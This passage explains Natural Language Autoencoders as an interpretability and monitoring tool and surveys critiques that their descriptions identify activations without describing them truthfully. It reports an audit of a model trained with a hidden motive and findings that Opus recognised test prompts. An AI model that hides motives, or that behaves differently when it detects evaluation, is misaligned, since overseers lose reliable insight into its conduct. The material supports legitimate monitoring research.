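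NLAs also helped with auditing. Anthropic had trained a model to have a hidden motive, and asked an AI agent to find it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, when the agent couldn't search the training data, it succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% with other tools. The descriptions also indicated that Opus recognised a test on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. This measure fell when the researchers made test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, reply that it would also fall if the activation recorded only how artificial a prompt looked, without any belief about being tested.

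### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

Šekrst and Geld mainly argue that the training checks whether a text identifies an activation, not whether it describes the activation. Suppose the verbaliser writes "mentions King Jungjong" for every passage about Korean history and "mentions Henry VIII" for every passage about English history. The reconstructor can learn which vector goes with each phrase, even if neither king appears in any of the passages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found errors of this kind, including a description that named a particular Korean chronicle when the text was about Korean records in general. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also reports a case in which the reconstruction depended on wording whose content was false.

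The training can also fail to reward a true description. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four equally likely activations, which are arrows of length 1 pointing right, left, up and down. The description "horizontal" is true and rules out half of them. But the average of right and left is zero, as is the average of all four, so the description doesn't lower the reconstructor's best possible squared error.

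*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measured the gap between identifying and describing in one published NLA. The test used the NLA's own reconstructor to pick which of several accounts best matched an activation. It picked the true account over accounts of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternatives were fluent accounts that differed by a single false claim, it picked the true one only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With a sample of only 35 and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, that difference could be chance. A human reader, who can't compare an account with the activation itself, would probably do no better. The paper is a draft and covers only one NLA, but it tested the easiest kind of claim, about what the conversation contained, and claims about a model's beliefs or plans are harder to check.

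Lek and colleagues examined the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models and found that over 75% of the claims in their descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the text. When they repeated the training on three models, false and unsupported claims became more common as the reconstructions improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found the rate roughly constant. The 75% may overstate the problem, because the judge compared claims only with the preceding text. For example, it could have marked the most valuable claim in the description of Opus planning its rhyme as unsupported, because "rabbit" had not yet appeared.

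Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust general themes more than details, and to give more weight to claims that recur at several nearby tokens, because these are more often true. They also check important findings by other means. In one case, Opus gave 491 as the answer to a sum, although a rigged calculator had returned 492. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and ignored the tool. The researchers confirmed this with an attribution graph, in which latents for numbers ending in 91 outweighed one for numbers ending in 92. They used the English description to decide what to look for, but still needed latents to check it.
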